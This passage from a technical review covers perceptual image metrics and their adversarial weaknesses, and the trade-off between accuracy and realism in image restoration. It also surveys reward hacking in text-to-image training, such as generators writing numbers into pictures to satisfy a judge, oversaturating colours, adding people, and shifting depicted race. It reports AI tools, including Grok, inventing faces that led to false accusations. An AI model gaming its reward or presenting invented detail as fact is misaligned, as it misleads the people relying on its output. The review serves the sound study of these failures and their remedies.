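| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS with AlexNet agreed best with people on ordinary pictures, but small nudges and one-pixel changes each reversed about four in five of its correct choices. Crude pixel distance withstood the nudges far better. DISTS withstood them best, possibly because it compares overall statistics of the features and depends less on exact positions. In a further test on 256 by 256 pixel pictures, the nudges reversed only 3.7% of DISTS's correct choices, compared with 73.3% of LPIPS's. But changing one pixel reversed two thirds of DISTS's choices on the small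 patches, so no metric in the table was safe from both attacks.

Ghildyal and Liu checked that the changes were invisible by looking at the pictures themselves, without testing other viewers. Their claim of invisibility is easier to accept for the gradient attack, which spreads tiny changes over the whole picture, than for the attack that alters a single pixel in a patch 64 pixels wide.

To test whether an attack on one similarity metric carries over to others, researchers slightly warped 2,726 pictures so that LPIPS with AlexNet reversed its choice, then scored the same pictures with eighteen other metrics. The warping reversed between 2% and 31% of the other metrics' correct choices. Adding 20 steps of small pixel changes raised this to 43% for LPIPS with VGG and 33% for DISTS. A developer who checks results with a second metric would therefore catch most of these errors, but miss the ones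 that both metrics make.

### Metrics trained to resist attack

One remedy is to include attacks when fitting the metric, as Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) did in *R-LPIPS*. At each training step, they searched for the small change to one damaged picture that most increased the metric's error, then adjusted the metric to still give the human answer. On pictures from enlargement algorithms, their attack lowered ordinary LPIPS's agreement with people from 71.4% to 58.9%. R-LPIPS lost less, falling from 71.8% to 63.3%.

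This gain looked small under a harder test. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran a 100-step attack that altered the original picture instead of a damaged version, which changes the original's distance to both damaged versions at once. R-LPIPS's accuracy on the same set of patches fell from 72.8% to 7.0%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the attacker could control nearly every answer.

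Croce and colleagues had more success by training CLIP to resist attacks before using it as a metric. Their best version scored 95.0% normally and 87.2% under attack on NIGHTS, a collection of pictures that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects. On the damaged patches that LPIPS was built for, it fell from 74.7% to 29.2% under attack. The training protected judgements about what a picture shows much better than judgements about fine damage, which matter most in restoration.

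These attacks mostly make a good picture score badly, but training a generator rewards the opposite error, a bad picture that scores well. Croce and colleagues showed this error too, by changing a plain grey picture step by step to raise its CLIP similarity to a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the score rose but the picture was only noise, while the robust version produced a recognisable likeness of the photograph. A metric that resists attack is therefore also a better training target, at least for the broad content of a picture.

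Some researchers now avoid relying on one score. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures, on the grounds that individual measures conflict and an optimiser can attack any of them.

### Why accuracy and realism conflict

A restoration model receives a small, blurred or noisy picture and has to supply detail that the picture lacks. Many different originals could have produced the same input, so even with a perfect similarity score, the model couldn't determine which one did.

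Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this forces a choice. They define distortion as the average distance between the restored picture and the original. They define perceptual quality by how closely the restored pictures, taken as a set, follow the distribution of real ones. The second definition corresponds to a test in which an ideal observer sees one picture and has to decide whether it is real or restored. The observer's chance of being right is

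$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat{X}})$$

where the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

For any task in which the input doesn't determine the original, there is a limit to how accurate and realistic a method's pictures can be at the same time. A method at that limit can become more accurate only by making its pictures easier to tell from real ones, and vice versa. The proof covers every measure of distortion, including distances between network features, such as LPIPS, though Blau and Michaeli found the tradeoff milder for measures that capture the content of a picture.

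The conflict is easiest to see with squared error. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible originals, weighted by how likely they are. If a blurred strand of hair could lie in any of five places, the average shows a faint smear across all five, which no real photograph would contain.

Choosing the most likely original avoids the smear but introduces another bias. Blau and Michaeli tried it on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, mixed with a few blank squares. As the noise increased, the method returned more and more blanks, until the results as a whole contained far too many, even though each one looked like a real item from the collection.

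### One number seen through noise

The trade-off can be calculated exactly for a single number. Let the true value $X$ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the measurement be $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is independent noise with the same distribution. Noise accounts for half the variance of $Y$, so the estimate with the lowest average squared error is $Y/2$, and that error is 0.5.

These estimates vary too little. The variance of $Y$ is 2, so the variance of $Y/2$ is only 0.5, whereas real values have a variance of 1. Anyone who saw many of the estimates would notice that extreme values were too rare, much as a blurred photograph has too little contrast in its fine detail. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 restores the variance to 1. The error then becomes

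$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y/\sqrt{2})^2\right]=1+1-\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.586$$

A third method draws a random value from the distribution of plausible values given the measurement, which is a bell curve with mean $Y/2$ and variance 0.5. The draws also have the right overall variance, but the error doubles to 1.0 because the draw's randomness adds as much error as the existing uncertainty.

| Method | Output for a measurement of 2 | Variance of outputs | Average squared error |
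|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate estimate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled estimate | 1.41 | 1 | 0.586 |
| Plausible draw | 1, give or take about 0.71 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Typical value, ignoring the measurement | any typical value | 1 | 2.0 |

The outputs of the last three methods have exactly the distribution of real values, so the methods are equally realistic. No one could tell from the outputs alone which method produced them, yet their errors differ by a factor of more than three.

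Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the whole curve between the accurate and the realistic extremes. They measure the gap from real images, $P$, with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far one distribution has to move to become the other. The lowest possible squared error is then

$$D(P)=D^*+(P^*-P)^2$$

for any $P$ up to $P^*$, where $D^*$ and $P^*$ are the error and the gap of the most accurate estimate. In the example, $P^*$ is the difference between the standard deviations, 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. Closing the gap completely adds 0.293² = 0.086 to the error, which gives 0.586 again. Closing half of it adds only 0.021.

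A developer can therefore gain a good deal of realism before accuracy falls much. Freirich and colleagues also proved that a suitably weighted average of the outputs of the most accurate method and the best fully realistic one gives the best method for any point in between. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) builds on the same curve to move between accurate and realistic restorations.

### When the input holds no trace of the detail

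Rescaling added little error in the example because the measurement still contained some information about the true value. When a detail has disappeared completely, there is nothing to rescale, and the model has to invent the detail to produce a realistic output.

Suppose a scan shows a faint smudge, and 30% of patients with that smudge have a lesion. If a lesion counts as 1 and healthy tissue as 0, the reconstruction with the lowest average squared error shows a grey patch of strength 0.3 in every patient, for an error of 0.21. No real scan looks like that, and a radiologist may take the odd patch as a warning that the scan is unclear. A fully realistic reconstruction has to show a crisp lesion in 30% of these patients and healthy tissue in the rest, but the smudge doesn't indicate which patients have the lesion. The reconstruction will therefore add a false lesion in 21% of them (0.3 ×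 0.7) and remove a real one in another 21%, which doubles the average squared error to 0.42.

Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than this doubling of the squared error. Freirich and colleagues showed that the full doubling is necessary when some parts of the signal are perfectly recoverable and the rest are completely lost. They think most practical problems are less extreme, and that random draws could usually be improved upon. But when Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs fourfold, the most realistic ones had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate ones, and none was near the best on both realism and accuracy.

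The choice of target pictures can make invented detail much more common than in the smudge example. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to turn one kind of brain MRI scan into another. Part of the training pushed the output to look like scans from a target collection, and they varied how many of those scans contained tumours. The network added tumours to healthy brains when the collection was weighted towards tumours, and removed tumours plainly visible in the input when it was weighted towards healthy brains. The altered scans still looked like ordinary MRI scans. Translating finished scans is a different task from reconstructing a scan from raw measurements, but the pressure to match a collection of real images is the same. Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to diagnose from such images.

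### Rewarding an enlarger for looking good

Enlarging small photographs is a common use of restoration, and developers have begun to tune enlargers with rewards. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of using CLIP-IQA as the reward. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to rate a picture's quality without reference to an original. They tuned three existing enlargers, each based on a text-to-image model, and tested them on four collections of real photographs at fourfold enlargement.

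CLIP-IQA rose in all twelve combinations of enlarger and collection, while three other quality scores fell in all twelve. On the two collections that included originals, the LPIPS distance from the original also got worse for every enlarger. With an enlarger called DIT4SR, for example, CLIP-IQA rose from 0.550 to 0.596 on one collection, while LPIPS worsened from 0.319 to 0.332. The tuned enlargers' pictures had local artifacts and a "painterly" look. Liu, Fan and colleagues compared three training methods on one collection and got the same result with each, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

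The declines are small, mostly a few percent, and the evidence consists of other automatic scores and sample pictures. But in every test, training on the reward improved only that reward's score and worsened all the others, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

They attribute this to CLIP-IQA giving one score to the whole picture and overlooking small defects. To build a better reward, they pasted regions from enlarged pictures into the matching originals, making 30,000 composites with known damage locations. They trained a network to mark the damaged regions and to base its overall score on that map. Tuning with this reward improved the three other quality scores in every test, and improved LPIPS wherever an original existed. DIT4SR's LPIPS distance, for instance, fell to 0.302. In a user study, people preferred the result to the untuned DIT4SR for realism 79% of the time and for fidelity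 77% of the time. The study didn't include the version tuned on CLIP-IQA, so it doesn't measure how much of the difference between the two rewards people would notice.

However well it detects defects, the new reward also cannot identify details that look realistic but are wrong, because the reward network receives only the enlarged picture while the enlarger is being tuned. It can penalise a smeared eyebrow, but not a sharp, natural-looking one that doesn't match the person's own.

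### Faces that nobody photographed

In September 2025 the FBI released blurry pictures of a man it wanted to identify after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah. People on social media soon posted versions sharpened with AI tools. CBS News reported that a sheriff's office in Utah shared one in which the tool had changed the man's face and clothing. Anyone using that picture to look for him would have had the wrong features in mind. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced.

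AI-generated faces did more direct harm in January 2026, after a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. People asked AI tools, including the chatbot Grok, to remove the officer's mask from video stills, and the tools produced complete faces. NPR reported that these pictures spread widely with a wrong name attached. Strangers accused people who had that name, including the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, and the newspaper had to deny any connection. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told NPR that no technique could accurately reconstruct an identity with half of the face hidden.

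The mask left the lower half of the face almost entirely undetermined. A blurred or unfinished jaw would have matched the evidence better, but it would have looked like a failure of the tool. No public evidence shows whether a realism reward made these particular tools worse, and any model that always returns one sharp face would have had the same problem.

### Measurements and uncertainty

Developers of restoration methods can reply that a model need not invent freely. They can constrain the output to fit the measurements, for instance by requiring that an enlarged photograph match the input when shrunk again. This rules out outputs that contradict the measurements, such as a dark coat where the input has a light one.

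Requiring a restored photograph to shrink back to its input still leaves much of the detail undetermined. Enlarging an image fourfold in each direction turns each input pixel into a block of 16. If shrinking averages each block, the input fixes only that average for each colour, which leaves 15 of the 16 values free. PULSE, a face enlarger from 2020, applied this requirement by searching for a generated face that would shrink to the input. Given a small, recognisable picture of Barack Obama, it returned a sharp picture of a white man.

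The other safeguard is to report the uncertainty. In the worked example, the answer for a measurement of 2 could be "1, give or take 0.71" instead of a single value. For pictures, a model can show several plausible restorations together or mark the regions where they differ. Showing ten restorations of the Minneapolis officer, each with a different jaw, would have warned viewers not to trust any of them. Freirich and colleagues note that many recent methods aim for varied outputs because a single restored image often hides how ambiguous the input was.

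Such a display is only as reliable as the model's estimate of what is plausible. If the smudge model had learned from a collection in which 90% of similar patients had lesions, about nine in ten of its draws would show a lesion, and a radiologist would see near agreement even though only 30% of patients actually have one. Tuning on a quality score can cause the same kind of error, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common whether or not they are more likely to be true. If a tuned model draws ten similar faces, it may have learned which faces score well, in which case their similarity is not evidence of what the person in the photograph looks like.

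## Image models trained on human preference scores

A text-to-image generator has no original image to match, so developers who want better pictures usually train it on a score fitted to human choices, on a judge that checks the picture against the prompt, or on both. Generators have exploited such scores since the first reinforcement learning experiments that used them. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues tried to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw the number of animals specified in the prompt. The vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead. One sample had the words "sixx ttutttas" above a group of eight turtles.

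Black and colleagues also trained on an aesthetic score fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and the generator's natural-looking animals turned into artistic drawings. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks, so the raters may have liked drawings. When Black and colleagues used the LLaVA reward for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the pictures matched the prompts much better, but nearly all of them became more cartoon-like. They suggested that animals doing human activities may appear mostly in cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would be an exploit. They knew of no general way to prevent such drift, so they chose by eye the last version of each model before its pictures deteriorated.

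### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues compared the side effects of different rewards on the same generator in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). They trained separate copies of Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, on four rewards: the preference model HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt are present; ORM, a vision-language judge that estimates whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector.

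The paper tracks eight scores during training. Each run raised the score it was trained on and closely related ones, but often lowered others. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered scores for getting the requested objects right, and shortly after 1,200 steps the scores collapsed. Training on the detector or the matching judge improved the object scores but worsened the HPS, aesthetic and technical-quality scores. Three more general scores did not improve steadily under any of the rewards.

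Training on HPS produced pictures with oversaturated colours and showy backgrounds. Training on the detector or the matching judge produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre, where they are easy to detect. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated because most of the gain still came from HPS.

All four runs also produced impossible objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking common to all the rewards. However, the separate score they built for such faults didn't improve meaningfully in any run, so training failed to remove the distortions but may not have made them more common. The saturated colours are a clearer exploit, because they appeared when HPS was part of the reward but not when the detector was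 used alone.

### Scores that miss a distorted object

To find out why training left these faults in place, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair came from the same prompt, but one was clean and the other had visible artifacts. They checked how often each score was higher for the clean picture, counting a tie as half right.

| Score | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
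|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM (prompt matching) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

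Random guessing would favour the clean picture about 101 times, give or take 7. HPS is within that range, so it did no better than guessing on these pairs. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did clearly worse. A generator trained on either might well learn to produce more distortions, since the flawed pictures tended to score higher.

The detector and the matching judge failed differently, by giving most pairs identical scores. When the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher about three times in four. In reinforcement learning, a tie does not train the generator to avoid defects such as a third arm.

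Hong and colleagues' own remedy is ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" three times the probability of "yes", the picture scores 0.75. Hong and colleagues improved only the wording of the question, not the model. They tried each wording on about 200 labelled pictures, had a language model analyse the mistakes and suggest new wordings, and kept the best ones. The final question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. This tuning on similar pictures gave ArtifactReward an advantage over the other scores in the table. Still, the result suggests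 that a general model can detect many of these faults if the question is specific enough.

### A realism rating that rose anyway

Hong and colleagues also tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. For example, a generator asked for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should draw mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture's realism, among other qualities. The table gives the realism ratings for Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters.

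| Reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

For the smaller model, GPT-4o's realism rating rose under every reward, even though the pictures had garish colours or malformed objects. GPT-4o may have missed the same faults as the other scores and given higher ratings to clearer, more striking pictures. Training the larger model on HPS raised GPT-4o's aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism rating. This counts against the simplest version of that explanation, that GPT-4o mistook attractive colours for realism, because both ratings would then have risen.

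The small model may also have been so weak that any of these rewards improved its pictures overall, despite the faults. The larger model made better pictures to begin with, so it had less to gain and the side effects mattered more. A single realism rating can't separate these explanations, because a recognisable subject can raise the rating enough to offset an extra limb. Human ratings of the same pictures, with distortions marked separately, would help distinguish them.

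Adding ArtifactReward raised GPT-4o's realism rating in all eight comparisons. GPT-4o was not used in the training, so this is better evidence than a rise in the ArtifactReward score would be. But both models are vision-language models and could miss the same things. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS also lowered the small model's aesthetic rating from 0.612 to 0.547.

### A preference model with five million votes

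HPS and Janus-Pro are modest by current standards, so these failures might disappear with more human data and a stronger generator. Ban, Hsu and colleagues tested both changes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026). They work at Arena, a company whose website lets people compare pictures from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained a preference model on about five million of these votes, covering more than 100 generators. They built it on Qwen3.6-27B, a large vision-language model, and used the usual Bradley–Terry link between scores and choices.

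They then used the preference score to tune FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the tuned model's picture with the base model's for each of 1,000 prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no change. Training on the preference score alone gave a win rate of 50.7%, and training on PickScore, an older public preference model, gave 46.1%. In both cases the reward kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. Both win rates come from the best of five checkpoints in each run, so a developer who trained to the end would probably get worse results.

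A second generator, Ideogram 4, got much worse. Its win rate after training on the new preference score was 26.6%, even though Ban and colleagues had added a reward for legible lettering. After training on PickScore, it was 33.4%. Ideogram 4 was the best open model on Arena's leaderboard at the time. Its loss may have been larger because a strong generator already does well on what the votes measure, so training can raise its score further only by exploiting the score's errors.

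### Adding checks on the prompt

Ban and colleagues improved the results by adding rewards for things that votes measure poorly. A language model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into a checklist averaging about 18 yes-or-no questions. The questions form a tree. If a prompt asks for a red hat on a dog and the image has no hat, the question about the hat's colour automatically gets a "no". A vision-language model answers the questions during training, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

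The checklist alone gave a win rate of only 36.6%, because the pictures lost detail and style. Combining it with the preference score raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator sometimes overdid the requested content. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The tuned model drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toy easier to recognise but contradicted the prompt.

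To discourage such additions, they wrote further questions about what a picture should leave out. These questions can also make pictures worse. A prompt like "cat in red moccasins" doesn't specify a background, so a rule against extras would leave it empty. They therefore applied the new questions only to the roughly three in ten prompts that a classifier had labelled strict. This raised the win rate to 64.2%, compared with 60.5% when the questions applied to every prompt.

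The table compares rewards on FLUX.2-dev, and those that include a preference score use the new preference model. GPT-5.4 is a more independent judge than Gemini, because Ban and colleagues used Gemini's judgments to choose checkpoints and had other Gemini models write the training questions.

| Reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
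| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference score and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with limits on extras for strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with exploit detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| The same, with exploit detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the model without detectors and the one with the veto | 66.0% | 57.2% |

### Why a veto works better than a bonus

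Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the model that had reached 64.2% and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled lettering, such as strings of false letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards cinematic photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. For a prompt requesting the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's book illustrator, the base model drew a storybook picture and the tuned model made something closer to a photograph.

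The two exploits, garbled lettering and excessive photorealism, each have their own detector. The first looks for garbled lettering in a single picture, where it is visible. Excessive photorealism is harder to judge from one picture, so the second detector compares the picture with the base model's picture for the same prompt. Each detector applies only where the fault would matter. For example, the photorealism check is off when the prompt asks for a photograph.

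The obvious way to use the detectors is to add a reward for passing them. Ban and colleagues instead let a failed check cancel any credit from the preference score:

$$\bar{z}=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the picture's preference score, rescaled so that an average picture gets 0, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A flagged picture with a score of 3 drops to 0, while one with a score of −1 stays at −1.

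A simplified example shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose the generator makes three pictures from one prompt. The first is striking but has garbled lettering and a preference score of 3. The second is good and clean, with a score of 1, and the third is dull and clean, with a score of −1.

| Picture | Preference score | With one point for passing | With the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
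| Striking, garbled lettering | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Good, clean | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dull, clean | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the added point, the picture with garbled lettering still ranks first, because its lead on the preference score is larger than the bonus. A larger bonus would fix this example, but it would also reward the generator more for dull pictures that pass every check. The veto ranks the good, clean picture first and gives no credit for avoiding a fault, so the detectors don't become a new target to exploit.

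The veto had a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% for the added reward. The gap was larger with PickScore, at 57.1% against 41.9%. The veto also did better with both preference models when GPT-5.4 was the judge. Turning the detectors on for every prompt, whether or not the fault mattered, lowered the veto's win rate to 55.9%.

However, the veto run did no better overall than the run without detectors, which had reached 64.2%. The veto changed which prompts the model handled well. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, and fidelity to the prompt for 16%, up from 9%, but it did worse elsewhere. Each model clearly lost to the base model on more than 200 prompts, but they had only 92 of these in common. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the two models' weights, which gave their best result, 66.0%. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run gave 64.4%, so most of the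 gain probably came from combining models with different strengths. Each setting was trained only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### More votes, and a vote on the result

The number of votes behind the preference model also mattered. Ban and colleagues repeated the training with earlier versions of their preference model, keeping the checklist and the limits on extras. The win rate was 53.7% with a version trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set of more than five million. The gain from 100,000 to 500,000 votes could be noise, because with 1,000 test prompts chance alone moves such figures by a point or two. The first 90,000 extra votes raised the win rate by more than the next five million did. Without the other rewards, the full set gave only 50.7%.

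The best evidence that the combined rewards improved the pictures comes from people. Ban and colleagues entered their models in Arena's public leaderboard, where visitors vote without knowing which model made which picture. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 points to 1190 without the detectors, and to 1202 after they averaged the two models. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

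$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The gain of 69 points means people would choose the tuned model's picture over the base model's about 60% of the time. The margins of error are about 14 points, so the total gain is clear, though the last 12 points could be chance. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to winning 53% of the time, and became the highest-scoring open model.

These votes rule out the worst form of reward hacking, in which the score rises and people like the pictures less. But they come from the same website as the votes that trained the preference model, so they measure whether the training pleased Arena's visitors, not whether the pictures looked more real. A visitor who asks for a storybook drawing may vote for a glossy photograph. A preference model trained on that vote would correctly predict the choice, but it would train the generator to follow the prompt less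 closely.

### People, cartoons and skin colour

Preference training doesn't consistently move pictures towards or away from realism. Arena's preference model pushed FLUX.2-dev towards photographs, while the aesthetic score in 2023 pushed Stable Diffusion towards drawings. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* that a newer version of Stable Diffusion drifted towards animation. Their preference model works on the generator's compressed version of a picture instead of its pixels, so training takes less compute. They fitted it to about 800,000 human comparisons.

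Early in training, Liu and colleagues' reward and a held-out score, PickScore, rose together. Later, PickScore stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, because pictures with people tended to score higher. It also switched to an anime or illustrated style whenever the prompt didn't specify a style. Limiting how far the generator could drift from the base model delayed both changes. Liu and colleagues also found that their score was higher for an attractive picture with small departures from the prompt than for a plainer one that followed it exactly.

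A change in who appears in the pictures is harder to notice than an unrequested person, because each picture looks normal by itself. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied such changes by adjusting the starting noise of three fast generators to raise various scores, while leaving the generators unchanged. They first found noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted that noise along the score's gradient and checked whether the person changed.

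Raising HPS made 89% of the people who had not appeared White appear White. Raising ImageReward did so for 76% and raising CLIP for 36%, while people who had appeared White nearly always still did. Raising ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men. When the researchers lowered the scores instead, most people who had not appeared White still did not, which suggests that raising the scores caused the change, not just the disturbance to the noise.

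They measured race and gender by comparing each picture's CLIP features with those of photos of real people who had reported their own. Since HPS is a modified version of CLIP, the search could have shifted these measurements somewhat without changing the person's appearance. A second test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race and gender, HPS and ImageReward on average ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts containing words such as "dishonest".

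PickScore was instead biased towards sexualised pictures. Raising it increased their share by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, with prompts as ordinary as someone holding a phone. Several scores also followed occupational stereotypes and were higher when the gender of the face matched that of most people in the job.

Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for noise and didn't train a generator, so these percentages may not carry over to a tuned model. But gradient-based training starts from the same gradients, and a preference score doesn't reward keeping the people in the pictures as varied as before. FID could detect a loss of variety across a set of pictures if its features reflected it, but a preference model scores one picture at a time.

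### Smoothing the reward

All the checks described so far target particular faults. Kim and Sim's defence, which rewards a picture for the lowest score among its close neighbours, is more general:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the picture $x$, and $\rho$ limits its size. Searching all the neighbours would take too long, so the method takes one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If this step lowers one picture's score from 0.9 to 0.4 and another's from 0.8 to 0.75, ordinary training favours the first picture and smoothed training favours the second. Kim and Sim also apply this idea to the generator's weights, rewarding the generator when its score stays high after a small unfavourable change to those weights. Combining the two methods worked best, and neither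 requires changing the preference model.

Smoothing helped most when Kim and Sim trained an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on HPS with a gradient method called AlignProp. On one set of prompts, training lowered the generator's PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21 without smoothing but raised it to 21.53 with smoothing. HPS, the score used for training, also ended higher with smoothing, at 32.0 instead of 24.9.

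The newer Stable Diffusion 3 improved much less. In one comparison, PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.37 after ordinary training and 22.41 with smoothing, so smoothing did little more than reverse the small loss from ordinary training. ImageReward, another held-out score, rose slightly more. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 people, but they treat it only as supporting evidence because it was small.

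Smoothing should work best against exploits that depend on precise pixel values, since a small change destroys them. Saturated colours, an unrequested person or a glossy photograph in place of a drawing would still score nearly as high after such a change, and the demographic biases would remain too. All of these come from what the preference model learned about whole pictures, and removing them takes different data or a separate check.

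### How far better rewards can be trusted

Developers can also train on several scores at once, but the scores can conflict. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, CLIP rose by 7% and a related text-matching score by 6%, while two human preference scores fell by 3% and 4%. They also found that the highest attainable score varies from prompt to prompt. A picture of a bare wall, however good, may never score as well as one of a mountain lake, and further training to raise the score may cause the generator to add a lake that the prompt didn't ask for.

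Their method therefore sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes many pictures from the prompt, and the method keeps those that no other picture matches or beats on every score. Training then moves the scores of weaker pictures towards those of the kept pictures. The generator has already reached these scores for that prompt, so training puts less pressure on it to exploit the scoring. A vision-language model also checks for early signs of collapse and removes any unreliable score that is causing it. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons. Even so, only 17% of the pictures improved on all four scores at once, so the average gains hid considerable trade-offs between scores.

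Preference models also go out of date. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, HPS version 2 predicted 83% of human choices on its own test set, but only 65% on its successor's test set. Accuracy can also fall within a single training run, as the generator's images change.

Preference scores are therefore largely untrustworthy when a score is the only target. Even training on a score learned from five million votes left FLUX.2-dev roughly where it started and made Ideogram 4 much worse. With checks on the prompt, the same votes helped produce pictures that people chose more often in blind comparisons. Detectors can suppress particular exploits, but Ban and colleagues could build theirs only after looking through a finished model's failures. Someone has to repeat that search for each new generator, and could easily miss a bias that isn't visible in any single picture.

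None of this work tested whether people could tell the tuned pictures from photographs. A developer who mainly wants pictures to pass as photographs would need a different reward, such as the output of an AI-image detector.

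## Image models trained against AI-image detectors

A developer who uses an AI-image detector as a reward treats a picture as realistic when the detector takes it for a photograph. The idea goes back to the discriminator of a GAN, a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The discriminator gives each picture $x$ a probability $D(x)$ of being real, while the generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a picture $G(z)$. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

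$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real}}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by telling the two kinds of picture apart, and the generator lowers it by fooling the discriminator.

Against any given generator, the best possible discriminator compares how common a picture is in the two sources:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

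If generated pictures follow exactly the same distribution as real ones, even an ideal discriminator can only guess, so it gives every picture a score of ½. But a weak discriminator can also give a score of ½.

### Why it matters whether the critic keeps learning

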